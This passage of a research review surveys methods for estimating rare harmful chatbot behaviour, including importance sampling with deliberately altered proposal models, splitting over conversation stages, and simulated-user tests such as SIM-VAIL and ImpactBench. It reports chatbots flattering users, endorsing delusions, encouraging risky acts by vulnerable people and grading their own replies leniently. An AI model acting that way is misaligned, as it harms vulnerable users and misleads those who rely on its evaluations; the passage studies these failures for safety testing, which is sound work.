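Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 rare events whose true probability they could find by other means. They used two small models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In most of the events, a particular token appears somewhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. At every step, the model assigns a probability to this token coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the text ends, then averaging over many texts, estimates the probability of the event, even if the token appears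 in none of them. With about a million texts, the standard error was 0.7% for an event with a probability of 4 in a billion. Counting appearances instead would take about 100 billion texts to estimate a probability of one in a billion to within 10%.

The table gives the number of samples needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column compares total computation, including training, and a figure below 1 means that direct sampling used less.

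| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples after training | Saving in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 50-token texts | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in any order | 0.66% | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |

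For single tokens in the range of the first row, the saving on GPT-2 Small stayed above 800-fold at all three text lengths and at every level of accuracy shown. Training takes about as much computing time as 46,000 direct samples, so the method saves computing time only for rare events. Its estimates are also rough when samples are few. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect whether an update has doubled the risk.

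Yang and colleagues compared their method, Iterative Unalignment, with that of Dorman and colleagues, which repeatedly cuts a text at a random point and rewrites the rest, favouring versions that score higher on a chosen measure. Both methods were accurate for a token with a probability of 6 in 10,000. For three tokens rarer than 1 in 100,000, the rewriting method never produced the token and so estimated its probability as zero, although it had slightly more computing time. Iterative Unalignment's estimates were within 36% of the true probability for all three. Yang and colleagues did not include the method of Angell and colleagues in the comparison because it needs examples of the event.

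The table also suggests that a realistic harm would be hard to estimate. Asking for three tokens instead of one meant that the method reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of only 35 or 11, rather than hundreds, partly because those events were less rare and partly because the copy had to learn many more ways of producing them. A harmful reply can take far more forms than three tokens can. The training signal would also be harder to define. For a single token, it is the probability the copy gives that token, but nobody has an equally simple signal for encouraging a delusion. A signal that responded only to open agreement would miss gentler encouragement, and Yang and colleagues explain that the penalty can't correct this omission. A signal that is too broad is much safer, because it mostly wastes samples on harmless text.

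### From random inputs to random replies

In 2024, Wu and Hilton posed an earlier version of the problem, in which the input was random and the output was fixed. They used transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of computer code, with each token drawn independently. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

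The importance sampling methods changed the inputs, not the model. One version made tokens more common at positions where they seemed to raise the target's score. Another took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the score. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

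Wu and Hilton compared these methods with activation extrapolation, which records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how often the activity would produce the target token. This method doesn't require finding an input that triggers the token. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches outperformed direct sampling.

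Extrapolation may still be worth pursuing because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, and some failures are almost impossible to find. For example, a model might compute a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly search for an input that gives one particular code, but it is easy to estimate how often that code would occur by treating the codes as random. A harmful behaviour with an obscure trigger could be similarly hard to find.

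Later work supports the concern about missed triggers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that searches over inputs often find no examples of the rarest tokens and so return an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which a developer would not have. The later paper also finds that their best extrapolation method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. For a safety audit, overestimating may be the better error, because it leads to unnecessary checks rather than the false reassurance of a zero estimate.

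Since then, researchers have moved from studying single tokens after random strings to studying whole replies to realistic requests. They now measure the chance involved in sampling a reply to a given input, where earlier work measured the chance involved in drawing the input. The per-turn rate depends on both the input drawn and the reply sampled. A tester could draw inputs from real use and estimate the query risk of each by importance sampling. Angell and colleagues call this an extremely valuable extension, but have not yet done it with everyday messages.

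### Access, size and the judge

To calculate an importance weight, a tester needs the probability that the real model gives to every token of a reply. Angell and colleagues also need the model's internal weights to alter it. The developer of a commercial chatbot has both, but outside researchers usually have neither, so an independent check would require the developer's cooperation. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal models might need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of a reply.

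Estimating risk over random inputs requires less access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a separate model to turn random numbers into prompts. The method was used to estimate how often ten open models and two leading commercial-class models would use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, so an outsider would still need to know what real users send.

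The importance-sampling tests all used small models without long reasoning. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending the method to reasoning models but have not tested it. The weight covers the reasoning and the answer together, while the judge evaluates only the answer. The extension is simple in principle, but the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and every token adds another ratio to the product, so the weights could become much more uneven.

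The judge's mistakes also carry over into the estimate, and the weights can magnify them. In the example with 500 samples, the proposal model gives acceptable replies 80% of the time and the real model gives them 99.99% of the time, so an acceptable reply has an average weight of 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one such reply, it adds 1.25 / 500, or 0.25%, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true risk. Human reviewers can therefore start with the flagged replies that have the largest weights. If one of them is in fact harmful, the tester has probably found a kind of harm that the proposal model produces too rarely.

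## Can rare harms be estimated over a whole conversation?

Rare harms can in theory be estimated over a whole conversation, but no published study appears to have done this for a long one. Importance sampling extends to many turns in principle, but over a thousand turns its weights can become so uneven that direct sampling works better. Splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier stages, avoids this problem. Researchers tried several versions of splitting on language models in 2026, but only for single tokens, replies or turns.

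### Multiplying the weights turn by turn

Angell and colleagues propose a formula for importance sampling over a conversation. A simulated user, which is a language model playing a person, writes the messages, and the proposal model writes the replies. If x_t is the reply at turn t, a conversation of n turns has the weight

[p(x_1) / q(x_1)] × [p(x_2) / q(x_2)] × … × [p(x_n) / q(x_n)],

where p(x_t) and q(x_t) are the probabilities that the real model and the proposal model give to that reply after everything that came before it. The rest works as it does for single replies, except that the judge labels the whole conversation.

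The formula leaves out the probabilities of the user's messages because they cancel. The same simulated user talks to both models, so a given message is equally likely after a given history with either model. The estimate therefore applies only to people who behave like the simulated user.

Angell and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the formula, and their experiments all used single messages. The formula is unbiased, but small differences between the two models compound over many turns. Suppose the logarithm of each turn's ratio is normally distributed with a variance of 0.01, independently of the other turns. Most ratios are then within about 10% of 1, so the proposal model differs very little from the real one. Over n turns the variances add to 0.01 × n, and the weight's relative variance (its variance divided by the square of its mean) is e^(0.01 × n) − 1.

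| Turns | Variance of the log weight | Relative variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 5,400 | 54 | 3 × 10^23 |

After 1,000 turns the average weight is still 1, but the median is about 1/150, so the estimate depends mostly on a handful of conversations with huge weights. If a fifth of the proposal model's conversations are harmful and their weights vary this much, the earlier formula for relative error shows that 11 million conversations are needed for an error of 10%. Direct sampling needs only a million for the same error if the true risk is 1 in 10,000.

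A useful proposal model would usually differ far more from the real one. In the earlier example, the proposal model raised the rate of harmful replies from 1 in 10,000 to 20%, which gave a harmful reply a log weight of −7.6 after a single turn.

A tester could reduce the variance by altering the model on only a few turns, because the ratio is exactly 1 wherever the real model writes the reply. With ten altered turns in a thousand, the relative variance falls to 0.11, but the tester has to guess which ten turns matter. The tester could instead let the real model write the whole conversation, estimate the query risk separately at each turn, and combine the results with the earlier formula for unequal risks. At 500 samples per turn, a conversation of 1,000 turns would take half a million replies. This could work for a harm that appears suddenly in an ordinary conversation, but it would seldom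 detect one that follows an unlikely build-up, because the real model would hardly ever write the build-up.

### Splitting a conversation into stages

Splitting makes an unlikely build-up common without altering the chatbot. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, trace one version, subset simulation, to structural engineers, who have used it for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail.

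The tester first defines stages that a conversation passes through on the way to the harm. They start many conversations with the real chatbot and record the share that reach the first stage. They then copy those conversations, each from the point where it reached the stage, until there are as many as at the start. Every copy continues with fresh random draws, so copies of the same conversation soon differ. The share of copies that reach the second stage estimates the chance of getting there from the first, and the tester repeats the process until some conversations reach the harm. The risk is the product of the shares:

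risk = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(harm, given the last stage).

If a conversation must pass ten stages to reach harm, and a quarter of the conversations that attempt each stage pass it, the risk is 0.25^10, or about 1 in a million. With 1,000 conversations per stage, the tester runs 10,000 partial conversations. The relative error is about 17% in the ideal case where every conversation at a given stage has the same chance of passing it. Direct sampling would need about 35 million conversations to match that error. In practice the error is larger, because some conversations at the same stage are closer to harm than others, and copied conversations share part of their history.

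The real chatbot writes every reply, so there are no probability ratios to multiply, and a long conversation does not make the weights uneven. A tester also needs little access to the chatbot to split a conversation between turns, because they can save the transcript and send it again as the start of a new conversation. If the chatbot remembers earlier sessions, they would also have to copy its memory.

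### An example with a false belief

Suppose a simulated user believes that his family is spying on him. The tester wants to know how often the chatbot will, within 200 turns, help him cut them off because of this belief. After every turn, a judge scores how strongly the chatbot has endorsed the belief so far, from 0 to 10. The tester uses scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 as stages and runs 1,000 conversations at each step.

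| Stage | Conversations that reach it, out of 1,000 | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 2 | 250 | 25% |
| Score of 4 | 200 | 5% |
| Score of 6 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Score of 8 | 150 | 0.075% |
| Harm | 50 | 0.00375% |

The estimated risk is about 1 in 27,000. If the tester had instead run 5,000 separate conversations from start to finish, the chance of seeing no harm would have been 83%. Splitting also produces 50 harmful conversations for people to read. The tester should check how many of the original 1,000 conversations these descend from. If all 50 come from only two, the estimate depends on what happened in those two.

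Now suppose the chatbot can cause the same harm in another way. In 1 conversation in 10,000, it treats the break with the family as an ordinary practical task and helps to write the letters, without ever endorsing the belief. The score stays below 2 until the harm occurs. The true risk is then about 1 in 7,300, but there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 conversations include no such case. If they include none, the estimate is still 1 in 27,000, nearly four times too low, and repeating the test will usually give a similar answer.

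If one such case turns up and the tester counts it, it adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, making the total more than seven times too high. If the tester discards it because it skipped the stages, the estimate is too low in every run. A badly chosen proposal model has the same effect in importance sampling. Splitting helps only with the routes to harm that its score can detect. For other routes, it is no better than direct sampling with the first 1,000 conversations.

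### What researchers tested in 2026

Five studies used splitting or a related method on language models in 2026.

| Study | What varies at random | Access needed | Rarity of the events | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The reply | Internal activity (a weaker version needs only text and scores) | About 1 in 100,000 on a tiny model, 0.25% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B | 1 million direct samples on the tiny model, 10,000 on Llama |
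| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | The prompt | Internal activity | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 billion direct runs |
| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | The prompt | Prompts and replies only | About 2 in 10,000 and above | Direct sampling in four cases |
| Wang and colleagues | The recorded attack, including the reply | The chatbot's replies and the judge's internal activity | About 1 in 20,000 and above, after scaling | Rates in the recorded attacks |
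| Dorman and colleagues | The reply | Replies only | Too rare to appear in 4 million samples | 4 million direct samples, which do not reach the rarest events |

Liu and colleagues apply Weighted Ensemble sampling, a method from molecular simulation, to single replies. The program generates many replies to one prompt in parallel and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the unfinished replies into groups by how they seem likely to end. It then refills each group with copies of its own replies so that all groups are the same size, and divides each group's total weight equally among its copies.

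Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished replies look harmless and 10 look worrying. After the checkpoint, there are 500 of each. Each harmless-looking reply has a weight of 0.00198 and each worrying one 0.00002, so each group keeps its total weight. At the end, the combined weight of the harmful replies is the estimated risk. The program always keeps some low-scoring replies, so it can still find routes to harm that the score doesn't detect.

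Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the replies, but the sorting greatly affects its precision. In one test, a very small model wrote a toxic children's story about once in 80,000 attempts, and each run of the method used 14,336 samples. When the program sorted unfinished stories at random, about 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Sorting them by their toxicity so far reduced this to 6%. However, a story's first few words seldom show whether it will turn toxic, and the estimates still varied so much that direct sampling would have been more efficient.

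The best versions sorted by the model's internal activity at first and by toxicity later. They needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, a modest gain. The average of their estimates was within 1% to 4% of the reference value, but that value came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples and has a standard error of about 28%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the same approach had errors of 14% for disinformation, 16% for hate and harassment and 26% for illegal goods. These errors were smaller than those of Angell and colleagues' method in the same test. Direct sampling would be expected to have errors of 9%, 7% and 28%, so splitting had no clear advantage over it for harms this common. A version that doesn't need the model's internal activity did worse, with errors of 32% to 61%.

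Weighted Ensemble sampling handles a change in the definition of harm well. When Liu and colleagues tested it with a wider definition of "toxic", the versions that used internal activity came within about 2% of the reference, while Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate far too low. A developer who revises a safety policy could therefore relabel old conversations instead of running new ones.

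### Splitting over random prompts

When only the prompt is random and the model is deterministic, an exact copy of a successful prompt would produce the same reply. The program therefore has to change each copy slightly, and it rejects any change that drops the copy below the stage already reached.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* does this with the model's internal activity instead of its text. As in Wu and Hilton's experiments, the rare event is that a particular token becomes the most likely next one after a random string. The program fits a probability distribution to the activity that ordinary strings produce and draws many patterns from it. It scores each pattern by how close the target token is to being the most likely, discards the lowest-scoring patterns, and copies and adjusts the rest. Some of the resulting patterns may not correspond to any real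 text.

The same work introduces a way of scoring estimates that handles zeros. If the true probability is q and the estimate is e, the loss is

the integral from q to e of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily low estimates are penalized relative to high ones. When ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high if α is 1.5, and nearly five times the penalty if α is 2.

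The tests covered models of one, two and four layers. With α at 1.5, splitting beat every older method on two of the models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation, the best older method, on the third. With α at 2, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. The reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

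*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies subset simulation to commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. The method, RareTrap, turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. It sends 1,000 such prompts, keeps the 10% with the most extreme replies, and slightly changes their numbers to produce the next set. One event whose probability it estimated was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cutoffs for the top 10% in successive rounds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the estimated probability was 3.4 in 10,000 after 3,700 replies. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 replies.

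In four tests on open models, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Nobody checked the two commercial estimates this way. The prompts are strings of tokens produced by arithmetic, not messages that people wrote, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones sent to Claude. Length is also an unusually convenient measure, because a reply must be fairly long before it can be very long. A reply can become dangerous without building up gradually in this way.

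### Twenty-turn attacks, measured one turn at a time

Wang and colleagues came closest to a long conversation. They had one language model pursue each of 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, with Llama-3.1-8B for 20 turns. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled the replies. Their method, SCARCE, ranks replies by the classifier's internal activity and uses that ranking to define the stages.

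However, Wang and colleagues estimated the rate of unsafe replies at a given turn, not the chance that a conversation contains one. Unsafe replies were common in their data, making up 5% to 25% of replies at each turn. The estimated rate across all users was low only because they multiplied these figures by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 in 1,000, and treated everyone else's risk as negligible. That assumption leaves out the ordinary users whose risk over months is in question.

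The estimates differed from the reference rates by an average of 2.6%, but the references themselves were uncertain by about 28% either way. The method also needs a correction from labelled data. It first estimates how often replies fall in a suspicious region of the classifier's internal activity, then computes

rate of harm = rate of suspicious replies × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of suspicious replies that are harmful and recall is the share of harmful replies that are suspicious. When Wang and colleagues moved to another style of attack and kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. With new labels it fell to 2.9%. A tester would therefore need enough labelled examples of each new kind of harm, which are hard to collect when the harm is rare.

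SCARCE's statistical guarantee limits overestimates. Under its assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate ever exceeds 20 times the true probability of the event it tracks. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are more dangerous in a safety test.

### Cutting and rewriting

The cut-and-rewrite method of Dorman and colleagues is a Markov chain, a process in which each new sample is a random change to the one before. The program always keeps a new version that scores higher on the chosen measure. It keeps a version that scores lower by d with probability e^(−b × d), where b sets how strongly the program favors higher scores. With b = 1, it keeps 14% of versions that score 2 points lower.

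The real model writes each new ending, so its probabilities cancel out of this rule and the tester needs only the text. Dorman and colleagues ran chains with several values of b, then used a correction from statistical physics to combine them and recover the true probabilities. For 100-token stories from a very small model, this gave estimates for levels of reading difficulty that never appeared in about 4 million direct samples. Doubling the chain length changed some of the estimates for the rarest levels by nearly 100%, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

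Many of the hardest stories to read were nonsense, including one that repeated a single syllable dozens of times. A chain that searches for high harm scores could likewise fill up with text that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. The chain also needs a measure that rises gradually. If nearly every conversation scores 0 for harm, the program has no basis for choosing between them, so Dorman and colleagues suggest building smoother measures that track the property of interest.

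The method would need a lot of computation for long conversations. Cutting a 1,000-turn conversation at a random point means rewriting 500 turns on average. Dorman and colleagues generated about 8 million story endings for each measure, and rewriting 1,000-turn conversations that many times would mean generating about 4 billion turns. Most rewrites would probably also remove whatever had brought the conversation close to harm.

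### From one reply to a thousand turns

None of these studies estimates the chance that a long conversation contains a rare harm. The C3LLM certificates cover whole conversations, but only five-turn ones, and they rely on direct sampling.

Splitting between turns looks like the most practical option for harms that build up gradually. It needs only transcripts and a score, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. In the false-belief example, the tester would need at most a million turns, each scored by a judge. But the evidence from single replies suggests that a good score is hard to choose. Liu and colleagues found that the obvious score, how toxic the text already was, worked worse than direct sampling in their main test. A judge's score for delusional conversations could have the same problem in the early turns.

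A fair test of splitting would start with a harm common enough to count directly. If 1 conversation in 1,000 leads to the harm within 100 turns, 100,000 conversations, or 10 million turns, would give a reference value with a relative error of 10%. Researchers could then check whether splitting gives the same answer with far fewer turns, and repeat the comparison with a second score based on different signs of trouble. If the two scores led to very different estimates, at least one would probably be missing a route to the harm, but similar estimates wouldn't rule out that both miss the same route.

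## Can simulated users stand in for months of real use?

Simulated users can reveal a chatbot's weaknesses before real people encounter them, but they can't yet show how many people those weaknesses will harm over several months. The largest recent tests stop after six or ten turns. Salmani and Lewis continued for 51 replies, but with only two requests. The simulators that cover longer periods do not measure harm. A harm rate from any of these tests would also depend on how closely simulated users behave like real ones and how many real users resemble each simulated one.

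### How to build a simulated user

A tester starts by describing a simulated user and what that user wants from the chatbot. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six aims to make 30 user profiles for SIM-VAIL, a test of chatbots in conversations about mental health. One profile in the supplement describes a person with signs of mania who is excited about a risky decision, such as a large bet or a sudden career change, and wants encouragement. The model playing this person must stay in character without revealing its goal, and must never ask for explicit methods of self-harm, violence or crime.

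The tester then decides how much of each message to plan. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses six-turn conversations and sets objectives for particular turns. In one example, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course. The simulated user has to mention an approaching deadline at turn three, but the model playing the user words the message to fit the chatbot's last reply. Every chatbot therefore faces the same pressure at the same point without a fixed script. The simulated user also has a second, hidden aim, to cause the failure under test.

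*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) builds each of the simulated user's messages in four steps. It compares the chatbot's latest reply with the user's memory of earlier ones, infers the user's emotion, decides whether the user continues the conversation, and then writes the message. If the chatbot repeats itself, the program records a bad experience, which can affect the next message.

In SIM-VAIL, the simulated user ends the conversation once it judges that the chatbot has failed, or after ten turns. This finds failures efficiently, but a real person's trouble may be just starting at that point. Running every conversation to a fixed length makes failure rates easier to compare, although real people leave at many different points.

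Finally, a judge labels the conversation. ImpactBench's judge decides whether one specified behaviour occurred. The benchmark covers 809 behaviours, 460 desirable and 349 harmful. Each behaviour has three scenarios, each scenario has a teenage and an adult version, and ten models were tested on every version, for a total of 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. In the cases experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the judge's 83.3% of the time.

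These conversations contain about 291,000 turns, but each model had only six conversations per behaviour. Six is enough to notice a failure that happens in half of conversations, but far too few to detect one that happens once in a thousand.

### SIM-VAIL's 810 conversations

SIM-VAIL ran each of its 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations and 6,329 turns. The profiles covered five vulnerabilities, which were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each simulated user played someone who wanted agreement with a distorted belief, permission for a risky action, reassurance that let them avoid something, a dependent relationship with the chatbot, agreement that their symptoms were trivial, or praise for an extreme state of mind.

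Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Claude models also scored each turn and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 clinical dimensions, such as sycophancy, stigma, unsafe medical advice and failure to respond to self-harm. The main results use the broadest dimension, "concerning behavior", on which 10 means clearly harmful.

Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD, but they also depended on the user's aim. Users with OCD received much more concerning replies when they sought dependence or help with a risky plan. Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy people with the same six kinds of aim, and these conversations scored significantly lower.

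The chatbots' scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, averaging 1.02, close to the minimum possible. GPT-5 was second at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. A reply scored 7 or more and the conversation then continued in only 2 of the 90 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with at least 482 of the 720 with the other eight chatbots.

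Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users and scored the individual turns, so its lead needs an independent check. When GPT-5 played the users and did the judging instead, Claude's average rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because GPT-5's comes from the original set-up. In a separate check, four models each scored their own replies more leniently than the other judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably the safest of the nine models on this test, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

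Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and others deteriorated gradually. In some, the concerning behaviour began just after the first turn and persisted, and in others the chatbot recovered after a period of it. A measure that stops at the first harmful reply would miss these recoveries.

The stopping rule makes the increase harder to interpret, because a conversation that fails early has no later turns. To sort conversations into the four patterns, the team filled in the missing scores by repeating the last one. The published test of the increase has 7,289 degrees of freedom, more than the number of actual turns, which suggests that it also included filled-in scores. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* worried that this method could hide later recoveries. In response, the team continued the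 stopped conversations to ten turns and found that this had a negligible effect on the results.

Two further experiments tested what drives the escalation. In the first, the team took 482 conversations, went back to the first reply that scored at least 7, and replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. In the second, they kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. Its later replies then scored lower for at least five turns. In the version of the analysis in the peer review file, they were 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on the ten-point scale. A chatbot's earlier replies therefore affect its later ones, as the results on long conversations suggested, but one safer reply lowered the later scores only slightly.

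The simulated users pushed towards their aim almost as hard after the safer reply, with the score for how hard they pushed falling by only 0.12 points. The team points out that the simulated users had instructions to keep pressing, and that a firm conclusion about how users react would need more realistic ones. SIM-VAIL can therefore show how a chatbot responds to persistent pressure, but not whether good replies would lead a real person to stop.

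### How far to trust the scores

The automated judge's scores were consistent. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and rewording the judge's instructions hardly changed its scores. The match with human ratings was weaker. For the published version, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States gave 488 ratings of single exchanges, which had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's scores. The correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange was lower still, at 0.41.

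The judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors disagreed with each other too much to provide a firm standard. The researchers had also picked similar numbers of exchanges from each of the ten score levels. In ordinary use, nearly every exchange would presumably score close to 1, and the judge would have to find a few bad replies among many harmless ones.

An earlier version of the study, by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, had the same design and reached the same main conclusions. It reported 6,367 turns instead of 6,329 and relied on one psychiatrist, a member of the team, to check the judge. Its F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the scatter within them, were also much smaller. A larger F statistic is stronger evidence that the groups differ.

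| Effect on concerning behaviour | F in the preprint | F as published |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 4.58 | 105.72 |
| Aim | 6.19 | 26.68 |
| Chatbot | 5.37 | 102.40 |
| Turn number | 18.77 | 517.73 |

The change probably comes from running the test differently, not from new conversations. In a related analysis, the statistic for the combined effect of vulnerability, aim and chatbot was 1.62 in both versions. The software's choice of baseline category can change the statistics for single factors, but not this one. Either way, a large F shows that the groups differ, not that any group's risk is high.

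SIM-VAIL can't estimate a rare per-user risk. It tested each chatbot with each profile only three times, and if none of the three conversations contains a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Across all 30 profiles, each chatbot had 90 conversations, and if none contains a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3.3%. All 810 conversations together have little more text than the history of one person who sends 30 messages a day for six months. The peer reviewer noted that users in some recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. When it announced the study, the University of Oxford warned against reading the results as estimates of how often such interactions occur in ordinary use.

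### From ten turns to several months

A simulation of months of use needs a calendar of events in the person's life, such as a new job or the end of a relationship, because these change what people ask. It also needs gaps between sessions, in which the person may sleep, see friends or become more upset. The simulated person has to remember earlier conversations, and if the real product has memory, the chatbot under test needs that memory too. SIM-VAIL used the companies' programming interfaces, which leave out product memory and other features of the consumer apps.

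The hardest part of simulating a user is making their moods and beliefs respond to the chatbot's replies. Suppose a simulated user is 30% certain of a false belief, and each reply that agrees with it removes 1% of the remaining doubt. After 50 such replies, the user is 58% certain. If each reply removes 5% of the doubt instead, the user ends up 95% certain. The second user may act on the belief while the first still hesitates, so the estimated risk could depend heavily on this rate, which the tester had to guess.

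LifeSim covers some of these features. It places simulated people in daily routines based on real movement records and gives each event a time, place and weather. A new event becomes more likely as time passes since the last one. The program then generates several things the person might want from an assistant in that situation and picks one at random, favouring the most plausible. Its benchmark has 120 users with ten events each and doesn't cover a fixed number of months.

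In LifeSim's long-history test, Duan and colleagues gave assistants a record of up to ten earlier events, then tested them on a final one. As the history grew, the assistants still handled stated requests well but became worse at recognising unstated needs. However, LifeSim scores helpfulness rather than harm, and leaves out health care, law and financial decisions. Another assistant had written the earlier conversations, so the test could not show whether a chatbot's own replies had gradually harmed the user.

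*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten people for 60 days, with six time slots a day. Each person has lasting traits and changing goals, plans and knowledge. An action can have consequences days later, and other people react only once they learn of it. For example, a launch may have to wait for a bank's approval, and a failed experiment may lead to another attempt.

Without this machinery, simulated lives became repetitive. In four simpler methods that asked a model to write the days directly, between 60% and 74% of actions were near-duplicates of others, compared with 22% in E2Sim. The models also tended to write happy outcomes, even when instructed to consider setbacks. Gong and colleagues therefore had the model write several possible outcomes, from good to bad, and picked one at random. When they removed the random choice, the share of actions that did not go as planned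 fell from 49% to 19%. A safety test with the same flaw would give its simulated users too few bad weeks, and a chatbot's bad reply may matter most in those weeks.

E2Sim simulates what people do, but not how they talk to a chatbot. A language model scores whether each simulated life is coherent and keeps developing, and Gong and colleagues state that these scores don't measure resemblance to real people. They ran each method only once. On the main score for whether people's changes followed from their experience, E2Sim got 52 out of 100, slightly below the simplest method's 57. E2Sim could supply the schedule of events for a months-long safety test, but someone would still have to add the chatbot, the vulnerable users and a judge of harm.

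### Are simulated users like real ones?

The doctors who checked SIM-VAIL rated its simulated users' messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% of them clearly artificial. But each doctor saw one exchange at a time, and messages that look plausible individually can still be far too polite, too long or too alike as a group.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for differences of this kind. They took 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, covering 16 subjects from travel to mental health, and summarised the task in each. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with a chatbot. Six were ordinary models playing either "a human user" or a more detailed character suited to the task. The seventh, UserLM, was a model that other researchers had trained on real users' messages.

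| User | Words per conversation | Distance from real users in feedback | Distance in personal disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, general | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, detailed | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, general | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, general | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
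| Gemma 3, detailed | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The six ordinary models wrote two to fourteen times as much as real people. Simulated users in general praised the chatbot much more, expressed joy more often, and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Giving the model a detailed character made its disclosures less realistic, apparently because it kept mentioning its backstory. Safety tests rely on detailed profiles, so they may have the same problem. UserLM came closest to real people, but its training data came from one of the two collections, which may have given it an advantage.

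Liu, Yun and colleagues conclude that simulated users could make a chatbot look better than it is, and there are good reasons to expect this for some harms. A chatbot can more easily respond well to a simulated user who explains in full sentences that he has stopped sleeping and taking his medicine than to a real person, who may write six words and mention neither. Real users also ask for another reply when they dislike the first, and each new one could be harmful.

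For other harms, the bias could be in the opposite direction. A user who praises every reply may encourage a sycophantic chatbot to go further, whereas an irritated user might interrupt the sycophancy. The study measured how users behaved but did not test whether the differences changed the rate of harmful replies. Its real conversations were also about single tasks, so they may not resemble a long exchange about someone's beliefs or feelings.

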